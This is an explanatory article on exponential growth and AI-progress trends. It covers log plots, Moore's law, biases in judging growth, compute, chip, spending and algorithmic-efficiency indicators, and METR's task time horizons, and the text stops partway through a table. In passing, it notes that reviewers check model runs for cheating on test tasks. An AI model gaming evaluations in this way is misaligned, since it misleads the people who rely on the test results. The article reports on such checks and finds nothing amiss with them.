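# Tracking AI progress with exponential trends, and how extrapolating growth curves goes wrong

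## Exponential growth and how to read it on a chart

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal stretch of time. Several quantities in artificial intelligence have grown roughly this way for years, including the amount of computation used to train a model, the money companies spend on it, and some measures of what the finished systems can do. Forecasters follow these trends because a steady growth factor makes a first forecast easy. They extrapolate, which means extending the curve past the last data point and reading off a later value. This works as long as the growth factor stays steady, but the mathematics does not guarantee that it will.

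### Adding and multiplying

Linear growth adds a constant amount at each step, while exponential growth multiplies by a constant. Exponential growth can look slower at first. *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law* (Teichman and Zamir, 2022) compares an author who writes 5 pages a day with a microorganism that splits in two every three seconds. After four steps, there are 20 pages and 16 cells. After five, there are 25 pages and 32 cells. After twenty, there are 100 pages and more than a million cells.

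The general formula is

x(t) = x₀ · g^t

where x₀ is the starting value, t is the time in years and g is the growth factor, the number by which the quantity multiplies in a year. This factor usually appears as "5× per year". Two other units carry the same information. The doubling time is the number of years T for which g^T = 2, and taking logarithms of both sides gives T = ln 2 / ln g. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so growth in orders of magnitude per year is log₁₀ g. To get from a doubling time of d months back to the growth factor, compute 2^(12/d).

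Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, publishes current figures in all three units. The table gives three figures from its *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated in November 2026. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and frontier models are those that were the most compute-intensive when released.

| Quantity | Growth factor | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year |
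|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× per year | 5.2 months | 0.7 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× per year | 9 months | 0.40 |
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× per year | 1.7 years | 0.17 |

In the first row, the doubling time is ln 2 / ln 5 = 0.693 / 1.609 = 0.431 years, or 5.2 months, and log₁₀ 5 is 0.70. In the second row, the doubling time is 0.693 / 0.916 = 0.756 years, or 9 months. Doubling time depends on the logarithm of the growth factor, so halving the factor from 5 to 2.5 does not double the doubling time.

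Orders of magnitude are the easiest unit to calculate with, because you can add them instead of multiplying factors. At 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, training compute gains four in about 5.7 years, which matches the roughly 10,000-fold rise that Epoch AI reports since 2020. Percentages are the worst unit at these speeds. Growth of 49% a year is a factor of 1.49 and growth of 400% is a factor of 5, so it is easy to mistake a factor of 5 for 500% growth. Savers often use the Rule of 72, which divides 72 by the annual percentage to get the doubling time in years. It correctly gives eight years at 9% interest, but at 400% it gives about two months, less than half the true figure.

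Some trends in AI are linear rather than exponential. One is the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI builds by combining many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale of model capability. That score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

### The log plot

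A chart with a linear vertical axis gives equal space to equal amounts, so the early part of an exponential curve looks flat and the last part looks like a sudden takeoff. If a quantity grows 5× per year, the curve has reached only 4% of its final height two years before the right-hand edge. The "knee" where growth seems to take off depends on where the chart ends. If the chart is redrawn two years later, the part that looked steep becomes part of the flat section, and a new knee appears near the new edge.

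A log plot gives equal vertical space to equal factors, so that the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Taking logarithms of the growth formula shows what this does:

log₁₀ x(t) = log₁₀ x₀ + t · log₁₀ g

This is the equation of a straight line whose slope is the growth in orders of magnitude per year. Suppose the line climbs from 10²⁴ operations to 10²⁶ in three years. Its slope is 2/3 of an order of magnitude per year, so the number of operations grows by a factor of 10^(2/3), or about 4.6, each year. A steeper line means faster growth, and a bend means the growth factor has changed.

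A logarithmic scale cannot show zero, and it shrinks differences that matter. On a chart that spans ten orders of magnitude, a model with twice the compute of its neighbor sits only 3% of the chart's height above it. The economist Irving Fisher, who campaigned for log plots in 1917, wrote that to anyone accustomed to the scale "it never misleads". *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs* (2020), which reports an experiment with charts of COVID-19 cases and deaths, disputes this, arguing that even specialized scientists do not get used to it. However, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, had 521 people extrapolate scatterplots and found that a logarithmic axis reduced their underestimation of exponential trends. The two results are compatible, since continuing a straight line is easy and is a separate skill from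 understanding what its height represents.

Three other shapes can pass for an exponential over a short stretch.

A power law has the form x = a · t^k, with a fixed exponent k. The squares 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 are an example with k = 2. Their growth factor shrinks at every step, from 4 to 2.25 to 1.78, so the curve gets less steep on a log plot. It becomes a straight line only when both axes are logarithmic.

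An S-curve, or logistic curve, starts out nearly exponential, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. An epidemic that runs short of people to infect follows roughly this path. On an ordinary axis, the curve is steepest at its inflection point, at half its ceiling. On a log plot, it is nearly straight at first and then bends toward the horizontal.

In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises fast enough that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. One example is x = C / (D − t), where t is time, C is a constant and D is that date. The quantity doubles each time the remaining time halves. With ten years to go, the first doubling takes five years, the next two and a half years, and the one after that fifteen months. On a log plot, the curve bends upward.

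A line may also have a kink where the fitted growth rate changes. Forecasters call the date of this change a trend break. The chip figures in the table contain one. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions of computing capacity grew roughly 6× in 2023 and have grown about 2.5× a year since 2024.

### Why some quantities compound, and the case of Moore's law

Exponential growth happens when the gains go back into producing more of the same thing. Interest added to a deposit earns more interest, and new bacteria divide to produce more bacteria. In both cases the amount added at each step is proportional to the amount already there, which is all that exponential growth requires. Industries have a looser version of this loop, in which a better product brings in revenue and part of that revenue pays for developing the next one. Nothing keeps the strength of that loop constant, so a steady growth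 factor describes an industry's past and may not hold in the future.

The first famous record of this kind tracks the integrated circuit, a chip that carries many electronic components on one piece of silicon. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Gordon Moore, then director of the research laboratories at Fairchild Semiconductor, considered how many components a manufacturer should put on each chip. Putting more components on the same piece of silicon, in the same package, makes each one cheaper, almost in inverse proportion to their number. But as the count rises, a larger share of the finished chips fail, and past some point the waste outweighs the saving. In 1965, the count that minimized the cost per component was about 50, and Moore observed that it had been rising by "roughly a factor of two per year".

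Moore extended the line by ten years and predicted 65,000 components in 1975. His graph had just five data points, on a vertical axis marked in powers of two, according to the electronics magazine EEJournal. He called the longer-term rate "a bit more uncertain" but saw no reason for it to change much for at least ten years. The Computer History Museum's *1965* reports that the projection came true.

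Moore (1975) revised his projection in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, where he also broke the past growth into its sources. Sixteen annual doublings from the first planar transistor in 1959 (a single component made by the flat-surface process that later chips used) multiply the number of components on a chip by about 65,000. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20, and finer lines, which let more components fit into the same area, accounted for about 32. Together these explain a factor of about 640. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", such as designs that wasted less of the surface on isolation and wiring.

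Moore saw no obstacle to larger chips and finer lines in the next several years. He expected less from clever design, because the densest memory chips had little wasted space left to recover, and guessed that it could supply at most another factor of four. He therefore forecast that growth would slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. Averaged over sixteen years, larger chips, finer lines and clever design had contributed about 1.21×, 1.24× and 1.33× per year, which multiply to 2×. Without clever design, growth would be 1.5× per year, a doubling time of 1.7 years, which is close to Moore's forecast.

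Moore's law, the best-known exponential in technology, changed slope within ten years of being first stated, for a reason that the straight line did not show. Mollick (2006) finds it odd, given this record, that the industry praises the law as "the only stable ruler" for companies to rely on.

### How people misjudge exponential growth

Without a formula or a chart, people mostly underestimate exponential growth by a wide margin. In the classic 1975 experiment, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed participants an air pollution index for 1970 to 1974, with the values 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked some of them to predict the 1979 value by intuition. The series multiplies by about 2.7 each year, so the 1979 value should be about 22,000. Teichman and Zamir report that 90% of participants estimated less than half the correct value, and two-thirds estimated less than a tenth of it.

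Wagenaar attributes these errors to people using far too small a multiplier, even though they grasp that the series multiplies. Timmers and Wagenaar report in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* that when the true growth factor per step was e^b, most participants answered as if it were about e^(0.2b) when they saw numbers and e^(0.04b) when they saw a graph. (The full model has a second constant for a person's general willingness to name large numbers.) For the pollution series shown as numbers, this means a perceived growth factor of 1.22 instead of 2.7, and a prediction of about 400. With the graph, the prediction would be about 180, barely above the last value shown.

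In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, Wagenaar and Timmers showed 128 psychology students the same growth from 3 to 148 in three, five or seven data points. More data did not improve the students' extrapolations. Those who saw seven points gave answers about a third as large as those of students who saw three. The proposed explanation is that people judge growth by the differences between neighboring values, which are smaller when the points are closer together.

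In *On getting it right by being wrong*, Hamann (2022) calls the 1975 experiment "seriously flawed" and objects that researchers cite it more and more anyway. Its exact percentages deserve some caution, but later experiments with quite different designs found errors in the same direction. In *Misunderstanding Savings Growth*, McKenzie and Liersch asked 99 undergraduates what regular deposits would come to after up to 40 years. They stated the interest rate, so nobody had to guess whether the trend would continue. On average, 90% of the students answered too low. A calculator made no difference. For $400 a month at 10% over 40 years, most of those who had one answered $211,200. That is the sum of the deposits plus a single 10%, and the correct figure is more than ten times as large.

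The evidence from real household finances is more indirect. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, define exponential growth bias as the tendency "to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively". They used American surveys from the 1970s and 1980s that asked people how much they would repay in total on a $1,000 purchase over 12 monthly installments, and then what interest rate that implied. Someone might say $1,200 and 20%. The true rate is 35%, because the borrower owes the full $1,000 only at the start and less after each payment. About 98% of respondents gave too low a rate, and households with a larger bias borrowed more and saved less. McKenzie and Liersch object that a person could make this mistake by forgetting that the debt shrinks, which has little to do with compounding. The objection is fair, so the study is better evidence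 that people who make such errors also make costly decisions than that exponential growth causes the errors.

People underestimate exponential growth less when it is stated as a doubling time than as a percentage. *Intuition and exponential growth*, a study framed around the spread of a disease, told one group that cases grew by 26% a day and another that they doubled every three days, which is nearly the same rate. The correct answer was about a million cases. The median guess was 15,000 in the first group and 256,000 in the second. This difference is a good reason to state trends as doubling times, even though the second group's median was still only about a quarter of the correct answer.

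### Small errors in the rate

Using a formula corrects this bias, but any error in the growth factor compounds along with the growth. Suppose a quantity grows 5× per year and a forecaster estimates 5.5×, which is 10% too high. After five years, the forecast is 61% too high.

Real disagreements are often wider than that. A doubling time of 7 months gives about 8.6 doublings in five years, or growth of about 380×. A doubling time of 4.3 months gives about 14 doublings, or about 16,000×. The five-year forecasts differ by a factor of 42, although the yearly growth factors, 3.3× and 6.9×, differ by little more than a factor of two, and a short or noisy data series may fit either. On a log plot, the two lines spread further apart the further they are extended past the last data point.

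Disagreement about the growth rate affects predicted dates less than predicted values. A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, so it arrives after 70 months on the slower assumption and after 43 on the faster one. That is a difference of a little over two years, from the same disagreement that produces a 42-fold gap in the predicted value.

### Trusting the line or expecting it to end

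People who argue about AI trends tend to read a straight line on a log plot in one of two ways. Some trust the line until new data depart from it. They grant that they can't tell from it when the trend will end, but they think it is the best available guide to the next few years, and they distrust anyone who predicts a ceiling before it appears in the data. Others expect every exponential to end, because growth in a finite world runs out of customers, materials or money, and they see a long straight run as an exception that needs explaining.

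Moore's law shows that dismissing an exponential trend and extending it unchanged can both lead to large errors. A reader in 1965 could have correctly reasoned that the number of components per chip couldn't keep doubling forever, dismissed the trend, and missed a thousandfold rise over the next decade. Extending the same trend from 1975 to 1985 would have produced a forecast of about 67 million components per chip, while Moore, who had lowered his estimate of the growth rate, expected several million.

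## Choosing inputs to watch, such as compute, data and investment

In 1975, Moore could foresee the slowdown because he had split the trend into larger chips, finer lines and clever design, and could tell that clever design would add little more. Forecasters can do something similar for AI by tracking its inputs: computing power, data, money and better training methods. Many things have grown fast without being worth tracking, so a good indicator has to pass four tests.

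An input worth watching should have some mechanism that makes its growth compound, because otherwise past growth gives little reason to expect more. Analysts should be able to measure it the same way throughout, since a change of definition can look like a change in growth. It should also move before AI capabilities do, or it gives no warning. Finally, it must still predict those capabilities. An input that once predicted them can stop doing so, because developers keep changing how they build models.

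The table covers five common indicators. The growth rates come from Epoch AI, except the one for datasets, which comes from Our World in Data, a website that publishes research on long-run trends.

| Input | Growth factor | Years covered | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5× per year | Since 2020 | Developers keep the figures secret |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× per year | Since 2024 | Unit sales are estimates |
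| Size of language-model training datasets | 3× per year | 2010 to early 2025 | Undisclosed sizes, units that don't compare |
| Cost of training | 3.5× per year | Not stated | Secret budgets, different meanings of "cost" |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49× per year | 2023 to 2025 | Estimated prices, peak rather than actual speed |

### Training compute

In 2024, Epoch AI called compute "the best predictor of broad AI capabilities we have". Analysts can easily estimate a model's training compute if its developer publishes the model's size and the amount of text used in training. Training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or part of a word). GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 175 billion ×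 300 billion operations, or 3 × 10²³. If the size is secret, analysts can multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run and the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice, though they often have to guess several of these numbers.

Leading developers now publish few of these numbers. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates for the company's Claude models have typically been too high. For the overall trend, Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 4× to 6× per year.

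The growth rate of compute also depends on which models an analyst counts. In data up to May 2024, Epoch AI found that compute had grown 4.1× per year since 2010 among all notable models, which include highly cited and widely used ones, and 5.3× per year among models that ranked in the top ten for compute at release. Notable language models had grown 9.5× per year since June 2017, because they started small and were catching up with the largest systems of other kinds. After they caught up, around mid-2020, growth among the ten largest language models slowed to about 5× per year. Extrapolating the frontier at 9.5× instead of 5× per year would overestimate five years of growth by a factor of about 25.

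Training compute predicts capability less well than it used to. When the European Union drafted its AI Act, pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, took 90% to 99% of training compute, according to an article that Epoch AI wrote with members of Google DeepMind's policy team. Developers have since added reasoning training, which improves capability far more per operation. OpenAI probably built o1 by further training its earlier model GPT-4o, which probably took less than 10% more compute. That training, together with more computing time for each answer, raised the score on a test of graduate-level science questions from 48% to 77%. The article argues that spending the same compute on more pretraining would have barely changed the score.

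Epoch AI's count includes pretraining and later training, but it also excludes the compute used to generate synthetic text for a model to learn from. For Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, this was about a quarter of the compute used for pretraining. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a larger one, so much of the small model's ability comes from compute that the developer used for the larger one. Training compute is still a reasonable way to identify which models are likely to be near the frontier, but a poor way to judge how far apart two of them are.

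### Chips and data centers

Companies have to buy chips before they can train on them, so chip sales are an earlier indicator than training compute. Epoch AI estimates sales for each type of chip and converts them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. It estimates that Nvidia shipped 551,000 H100 and H200 chips in the first quarter of 2024, with a range of 467,000 to 647,000. For the v5p, a chip that Google designs for its own data centers, the estimate is 83,000, with a proportionally wider range of 59,000 to 110,000. Epoch AI has no revenue model for the Chinese company Huawei and cautions against taking the ranges too literally. The data also include sold chips that still lack a building or a power connection.

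Sales are a flow, while the world's total computing power is a stock, and the two can grow at different rates. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the stock tripled while new installations grew 2.7×. Suppose the stock was 1 unit at the end of 2024 and 3 units a year later, so that companies added 2 units in 2025. If additions grow 2.5× in 2026, to 5 units, the stock reaches 8 units, ignoring old chips going out of use. The stock has then grown 2.7×, even though additions grew only 2.5×. Growth in the stock lags behind growth in sales, so a forecaster who wants to notice a change early should watch sales.

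Data center construction gives even earlier warning, because a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build and Epoch AI follows the work through satellite images and permits. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest is now SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with an estimated 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Two more doublings would bring the largest site to 6 million by January 2028, but Meta's Hyperion, which Epoch AI names as a future leader, should have only 3.7 million by then. Unless someone builds a larger site, capacity will fall below the trend, and the building plans show this more than a year ahead.

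Chip sales and buildings don't show how the chips are used. OpenAI has disclosed that its capacity, measured in electrical power, rose from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts this to a 17-fold rise in computing power, which is larger than the rise in electrical power because newer chips do more work per watt. But about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving users, a larger share than in 2024, so its compute for research and training grew more slowly than the total.

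### Data

Training datasets for notable AI systems of all kinds have doubled in size every eight to nine months since 2010, and those for language models have tripled every year, according to Our World in Data. Researchers mostly take these sizes from what developers publish, so the series has fewer new entries as developers publish less. The units are also hard to compare. The full series runs from 40 data points for Theseus, the maze-solving mechanical mouse that Claude Shannon built in 1950, to trillions for modern systems, and it counts a step in a maze and a word of text as one data point each.

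Dataset size has no strong compounding mechanism of its own. Developers use more data because they have more compute, and a larger model needs more text to use that compute well. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so if compute grows 5× per year and data grows 3×, the number of parameters can grow only about 1.7× (5/3). Dataset size therefore adds little to a forecast that already includes training compute, except as a warning that the supply of human-written text is finite.

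### Spending and what a dollar buys

Spending has the clearest reason to compound, since better models attract customers and investors, whose money pays for the next models. But spending can be measured in several ways, and the 3.5× in the table is growth in the cost of training. A developer's total compute spending also covers experiments and serving users, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts its growth at 4× per year for Anthropic and 3× for OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

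The capital expenditure of the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centers, has grown much more slowly. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) reported that it had quadrupled in the little over three years since OpenAI released GPT-4, or about 1.5× per year. If these rates are right, spending on training has grown partly by taking a larger share of the industry's budget, and that share can't grow forever. Adding the figures together would count the same hardware twice, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from cloud companies.

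Performance per dollar measures how much computing power that money buys. Epoch AI calculates it for each quarter as

performance per dollar = Σ (performance of chip × units sold) / Σ (price of chip × units sold)

where the sums run over 24 types of chip and prices are in constant 2025 dollars. Chips that attract more spending carry more weight, so the result describes what buyers got on average. A trend line through the twelve quarters from 2023 to 2025 rises 49% per year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%.

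Growth was uneven around that average. Performance per dollar rose only 6% per year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips. The average is about the same over a longer period. Nvidia's GB300 has about 200 times the performance of its P100 and costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016. That is a 37-fold gain in performance per dollar over nine years, or about 1.49× per year.

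Most of these chips have no list price, so Epoch AI uses one representative price for each, drawn from reported deals and executives' statements. For Google's and Amazon's own chips, it uses the manufacturing cost, which makes them look cheaper than they would be for an outside buyer. It takes performance from specification sheets, which give a peak speed that real workloads seldom reach, partly because of memory. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds that the speed of 16-bit arithmetic on Nvidia's data center chips doubled every 1.43 years, while the size and speed of their memory doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. A program that spends its time waiting for memory therefore gains much less from a new chip than the specification sheet suggests.

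### How much of compute growth is money

The compute in a training run equals the money spent on it times the computing power that each dollar buys. Its growth factor is therefore the product of the other two:

3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2

Spending grows 3.5× per year, and better hardware contributes a further factor of about 1.5. Their product is close to the 5× yearly growth in training compute that Epoch AI finds by looking at the models themselves. In orders of magnitude, spending adds log₁₀ 3.5 = 0.54 per year and better hardware adds 0.17, so spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth.

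If spending on training stopped rising, compute would double about every 1.7 years instead of every 5 months, and a thousandfold increase would take 17 years instead of a little over four. If spending growth slowed to 1.5× per year, the growth rate of the hyperscalers' capital expenditure, compute would grow about 2.2× per year and double roughly every ten months.

The close match between 5.2 and 5 is partly luck. The compute trend starts in 2020 and the hardware trend in 2023, while Epoch AI's dashboard gives no dates for the cost trend. Growth in the hardware trend was 1.06× per year until mid-2024 and about 2× per year after that. If spending had grown at a constant 3.5× per year, training compute would have grown 3.7× per year in the first period and about 7× in the second. The confidence intervals are wide enough that spending growth from about 2.4× to 4.4× per year would fit the other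 two figures.

The two measures also treat number formats differently. A chip can often do twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI's hardware measure multiplies each operation by its number of bits, which cancels this advantage, while training compute counts every operation equally. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training can therefore get up to twice the training compute for the same money, with no change in the measured performance per dollar.

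### Algorithmic efficiency

Developers can also get a better model from the same compute by improving its design, its data or the training procedure. Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute it takes to reach a given level of performance. If it improves 3× per year, a result that takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations this year will take 3 × 10²⁴ next year and 10²⁴ the year after. Physical compute alone therefore understates progress. If physical compute also grows 5× per year, developers can achieve each year what would have taken 15× the previous year's compute with the previous year's methods.

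The 3× figure comes from a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, who studied the pretraining of language models between 2012 and 2023. A newer estimate is twice as high. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many benchmarks into a single capability score and modeled it as

C = k · ln F + b

where C is the score, F is training compute, k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models. Each generation contains four models of different sizes with the same training recipe, so differences in score within a generation should come from compute. The average k was 0.168. Holding k at that value, they found that b rose by 0.297 per year among the most capable models. The same gain from compute alone would take an increase of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6×.

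This result depends heavily on k. Using only the Llama 2 models gives 4× per year, and using only Llama 3.1 gives 20×. The full range runs from 1× to 50×. A smaller k means that extra compute accounts for less of the improvement and algorithms account for more. The method also assumes that k is the same at every scale, although a new technique may save proportionally more compute in a large training run than in a small one. When Ho and colleagues followed the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones, their central estimate rose to 9×.

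Whether algorithmic progress is 3× or 6× per year affects whether compute or algorithms contributes more to overall progress. If physical compute grows 5× per year, it accounts for 59% of the combined growth (in logarithms) on the older estimate of 3× and 47% on the newer estimate of 6×. The newer estimate fits better with Kaplan's statement that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capability.

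Estimates are even higher for catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match what an earlier model could do. An analysis of models from 2023 to 2025 took a series of capability levels and, for each, drew a line through the models that had reached it with the least compute so far. The compute needed fell 16× per year at the median level and about 60× per year in a weighted average. Excluding two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, left the median at 16× and lowered the average to 44×. Both models are widely thought to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could match them with much less. A critic had argued that these two models drove the results, but withdrew the objection after seeing the figures without them.

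The critic's other complaint is better supported. The results for individual levels ranged from about 2× to 30,000× per year, and choices that should hardly matter changed the average a lot. Catching up is also easier than leading, because a later developer can train on a stronger model's output and knows in advance that the goal is reachable. The 16× to 60× range is relevant to how quickly a capability spreads to developers with less compute, but multiplying it by the growth in physical compute to forecast the frontier would be a mistake.

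Prices are easier to observe than training compute. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 5× to 10× per year. Dividing by the 1.49× from cheaper hardware leaves 3.4× to 6.7×, similar to the two estimates by Ho and colleagues. But the price of using a model also falls when competition cuts profit margins, so this agreement only weakly supports those estimates.

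Raw compute can also understate growth in the use of AI. Running a trained model is called inference, and agents, which work through tasks in many steps, need a lot of it. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combined chip sales with an index of how well different chips run models. By this measure, capacity to run agents grew 4.6× in a year, while raw compute, counted in 8-bit operations, grew 2.6×. Each unit of raw compute could support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Of the 0.66 orders of magnitude of growth, 0.41 came from more raw compute and 0.25 from better inference performance, so anyone who forecast the number of agents from chip sales alone would have missed more than a third of it.

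### Measurements from inside the laboratories

Outsiders can estimate how many chips a developer has, but they can't see how it divides them between research and customers, or how much of that research its own AI does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measurements to fill this gap. The company published the proposal in September 2026, and Wheatley (2026) covered it that month in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*.

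Three measurements to watch at an AI company are the share of AI research and development that AI performs, how well the company can oversee and intervene in the actions AI agents take on its systems, and how it allocates its compute. Anthropic published a snapshot of its own figures and said it plans to bring in independent evaluators, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, to monitor such figures.

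The share of research that AI performs can compound, because AI that speeds up research helps to build better AI. It should also change before the capabilities of released models do. But a share can't exceed 100%, so its growth must slow even if AI's contribution keeps growing. A rise of only nine percentage points, from 90% to 99%, cuts the part left to humans by a factor of ten. Figures for compute allocation would show whether a rise in total compute is going into new models or into serving customers. Measurements of oversight track whether control keeps up with AI agents, and aren't a direct input to a growth forecast.

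Data from one point in time can't establish a trend, and comparing developers would require them to use the same definitions. Usage at a single company can also grow at rates that don't last. Epoch AI estimates that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers has recently doubled about every month, which would multiply it by about 4,000 if it continued for a full year.

Outside evaluators can check a company's figures, but they may not be able to publish what they find. An early example is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), which covered the assessment, reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR could state its main conclusions about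 risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Even people who had seen all of that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

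## Choosing a measure of what AI systems can do

Analysts measure compute in operations and spending in dollars, so a doubling of either has a clear meaning. AI capability has no such unit. Researchers have to construct one, usually from test results, and their choice largely determines whether progress looks linear or exponential.

### Percentage scores and their ceilings

Most benchmarks report the share of questions a model answers correctly. This share cannot grow exponentially for long, however fast the models improve, because it cannot exceed 100%. A score of 5% can double four times, to 80%, but not a fifth time.

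Scores also bunch up at both ends of the scale. Suppose a model's ability rises by exactly one unit a year, and its chance of answering a question correctly follows a logistic curve:

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |
| Odds of a correct answer | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 20 |

The score gains 7 points in the first year, 23 in the third and 7 in the last. The first three years alone would look like an acceleration, and the last three alone would look like a slowdown. The odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) multiply by 2.7 every year. The same models therefore show linear growth in ability, an S-curve in scores and exponential growth in odds.

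A benchmark ceiling is the score above which a test no longer distinguishes between strong systems. It is often below 100%, because some questions have faulty answer keys. A test can also have a floor, since guessing earns 25% when each question has four options. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

Test designers can't easily avoid a trade-off between range and precision. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that 1,000 questions of similar difficulty measure a narrow range of ability precisely. If the same number of questions covers a wide range, only a few sit at each level, and the results get noisy. To deal with this, METR expresses difficulty as the time humans need to complete a task, while Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale.

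### Building the time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs to do the task. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that the time experts need for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. Models seem to have more trouble stringing many actions together than carrying out any single step.

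The measurement starts with a suite of tasks. The suite in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, and the longest take more than a day. Each task is self-contained, and a program scores the result as pass or fail.

METR then pays professionals to do the tasks and times them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they have about five years of relevant experience on average. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two. Where it has no reliable timing, it mostly uses an expert's estimate. The professionals start each task without background knowledge of the project, so a "two-hour task" is one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who already knew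 the project might need much less time.

Next, each model attempts every task several times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. METR fits a curve to the results of each model separately. With a little rearranging, its formula is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and h and β are numbers fitted to the model's results. Plotted against the logarithm of t, this is a falling logistic curve. When t equals h, the formula gives exactly 1/2, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

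Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, h · (1/4)^(1/β). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6. Someone who needs this model to succeed four times out of five can therefore expect it to handle tasks only about a tenth as long as those it completes half the time.

Neither figure is the length of time a model works on its own, because models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that the model has an even chance of passing every task of that length. When METR looked at tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to the horizon it had then estimated for OpenAI's GPT-5, the model always passed about a third of them, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

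The last step is to plot the horizons of the leading models on a logarithmic axis against their release dates and fit a straight line. METR gets a doubling time of 196.5 days since 2019 and 130.8 days for models since 2023, or growth factors of about 3.6× and 6.9× per year. For models before 2023, the longer series uses estimates from an older suite. METR estimates the horizons without using release dates, so the method doesn't force the points onto a line.

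The choice of tasks affects the slope. When METR moved from its original 170 tasks to the current 228, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. The doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. The models were the same, although METR had re-estimated only some of them. It thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, which changes the trend slightly.

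### How the tasks ran out

Understanding AI points out that to locate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it passes. Long tasks are scarce because they are expensive to write and time. The suite has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, but METR timed people on only five of them and estimated how long the rest take. Only five tasks in the suite take 16 hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours.

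The confidence intervals show the effect:

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval | Upper end ÷ lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 12.5 |

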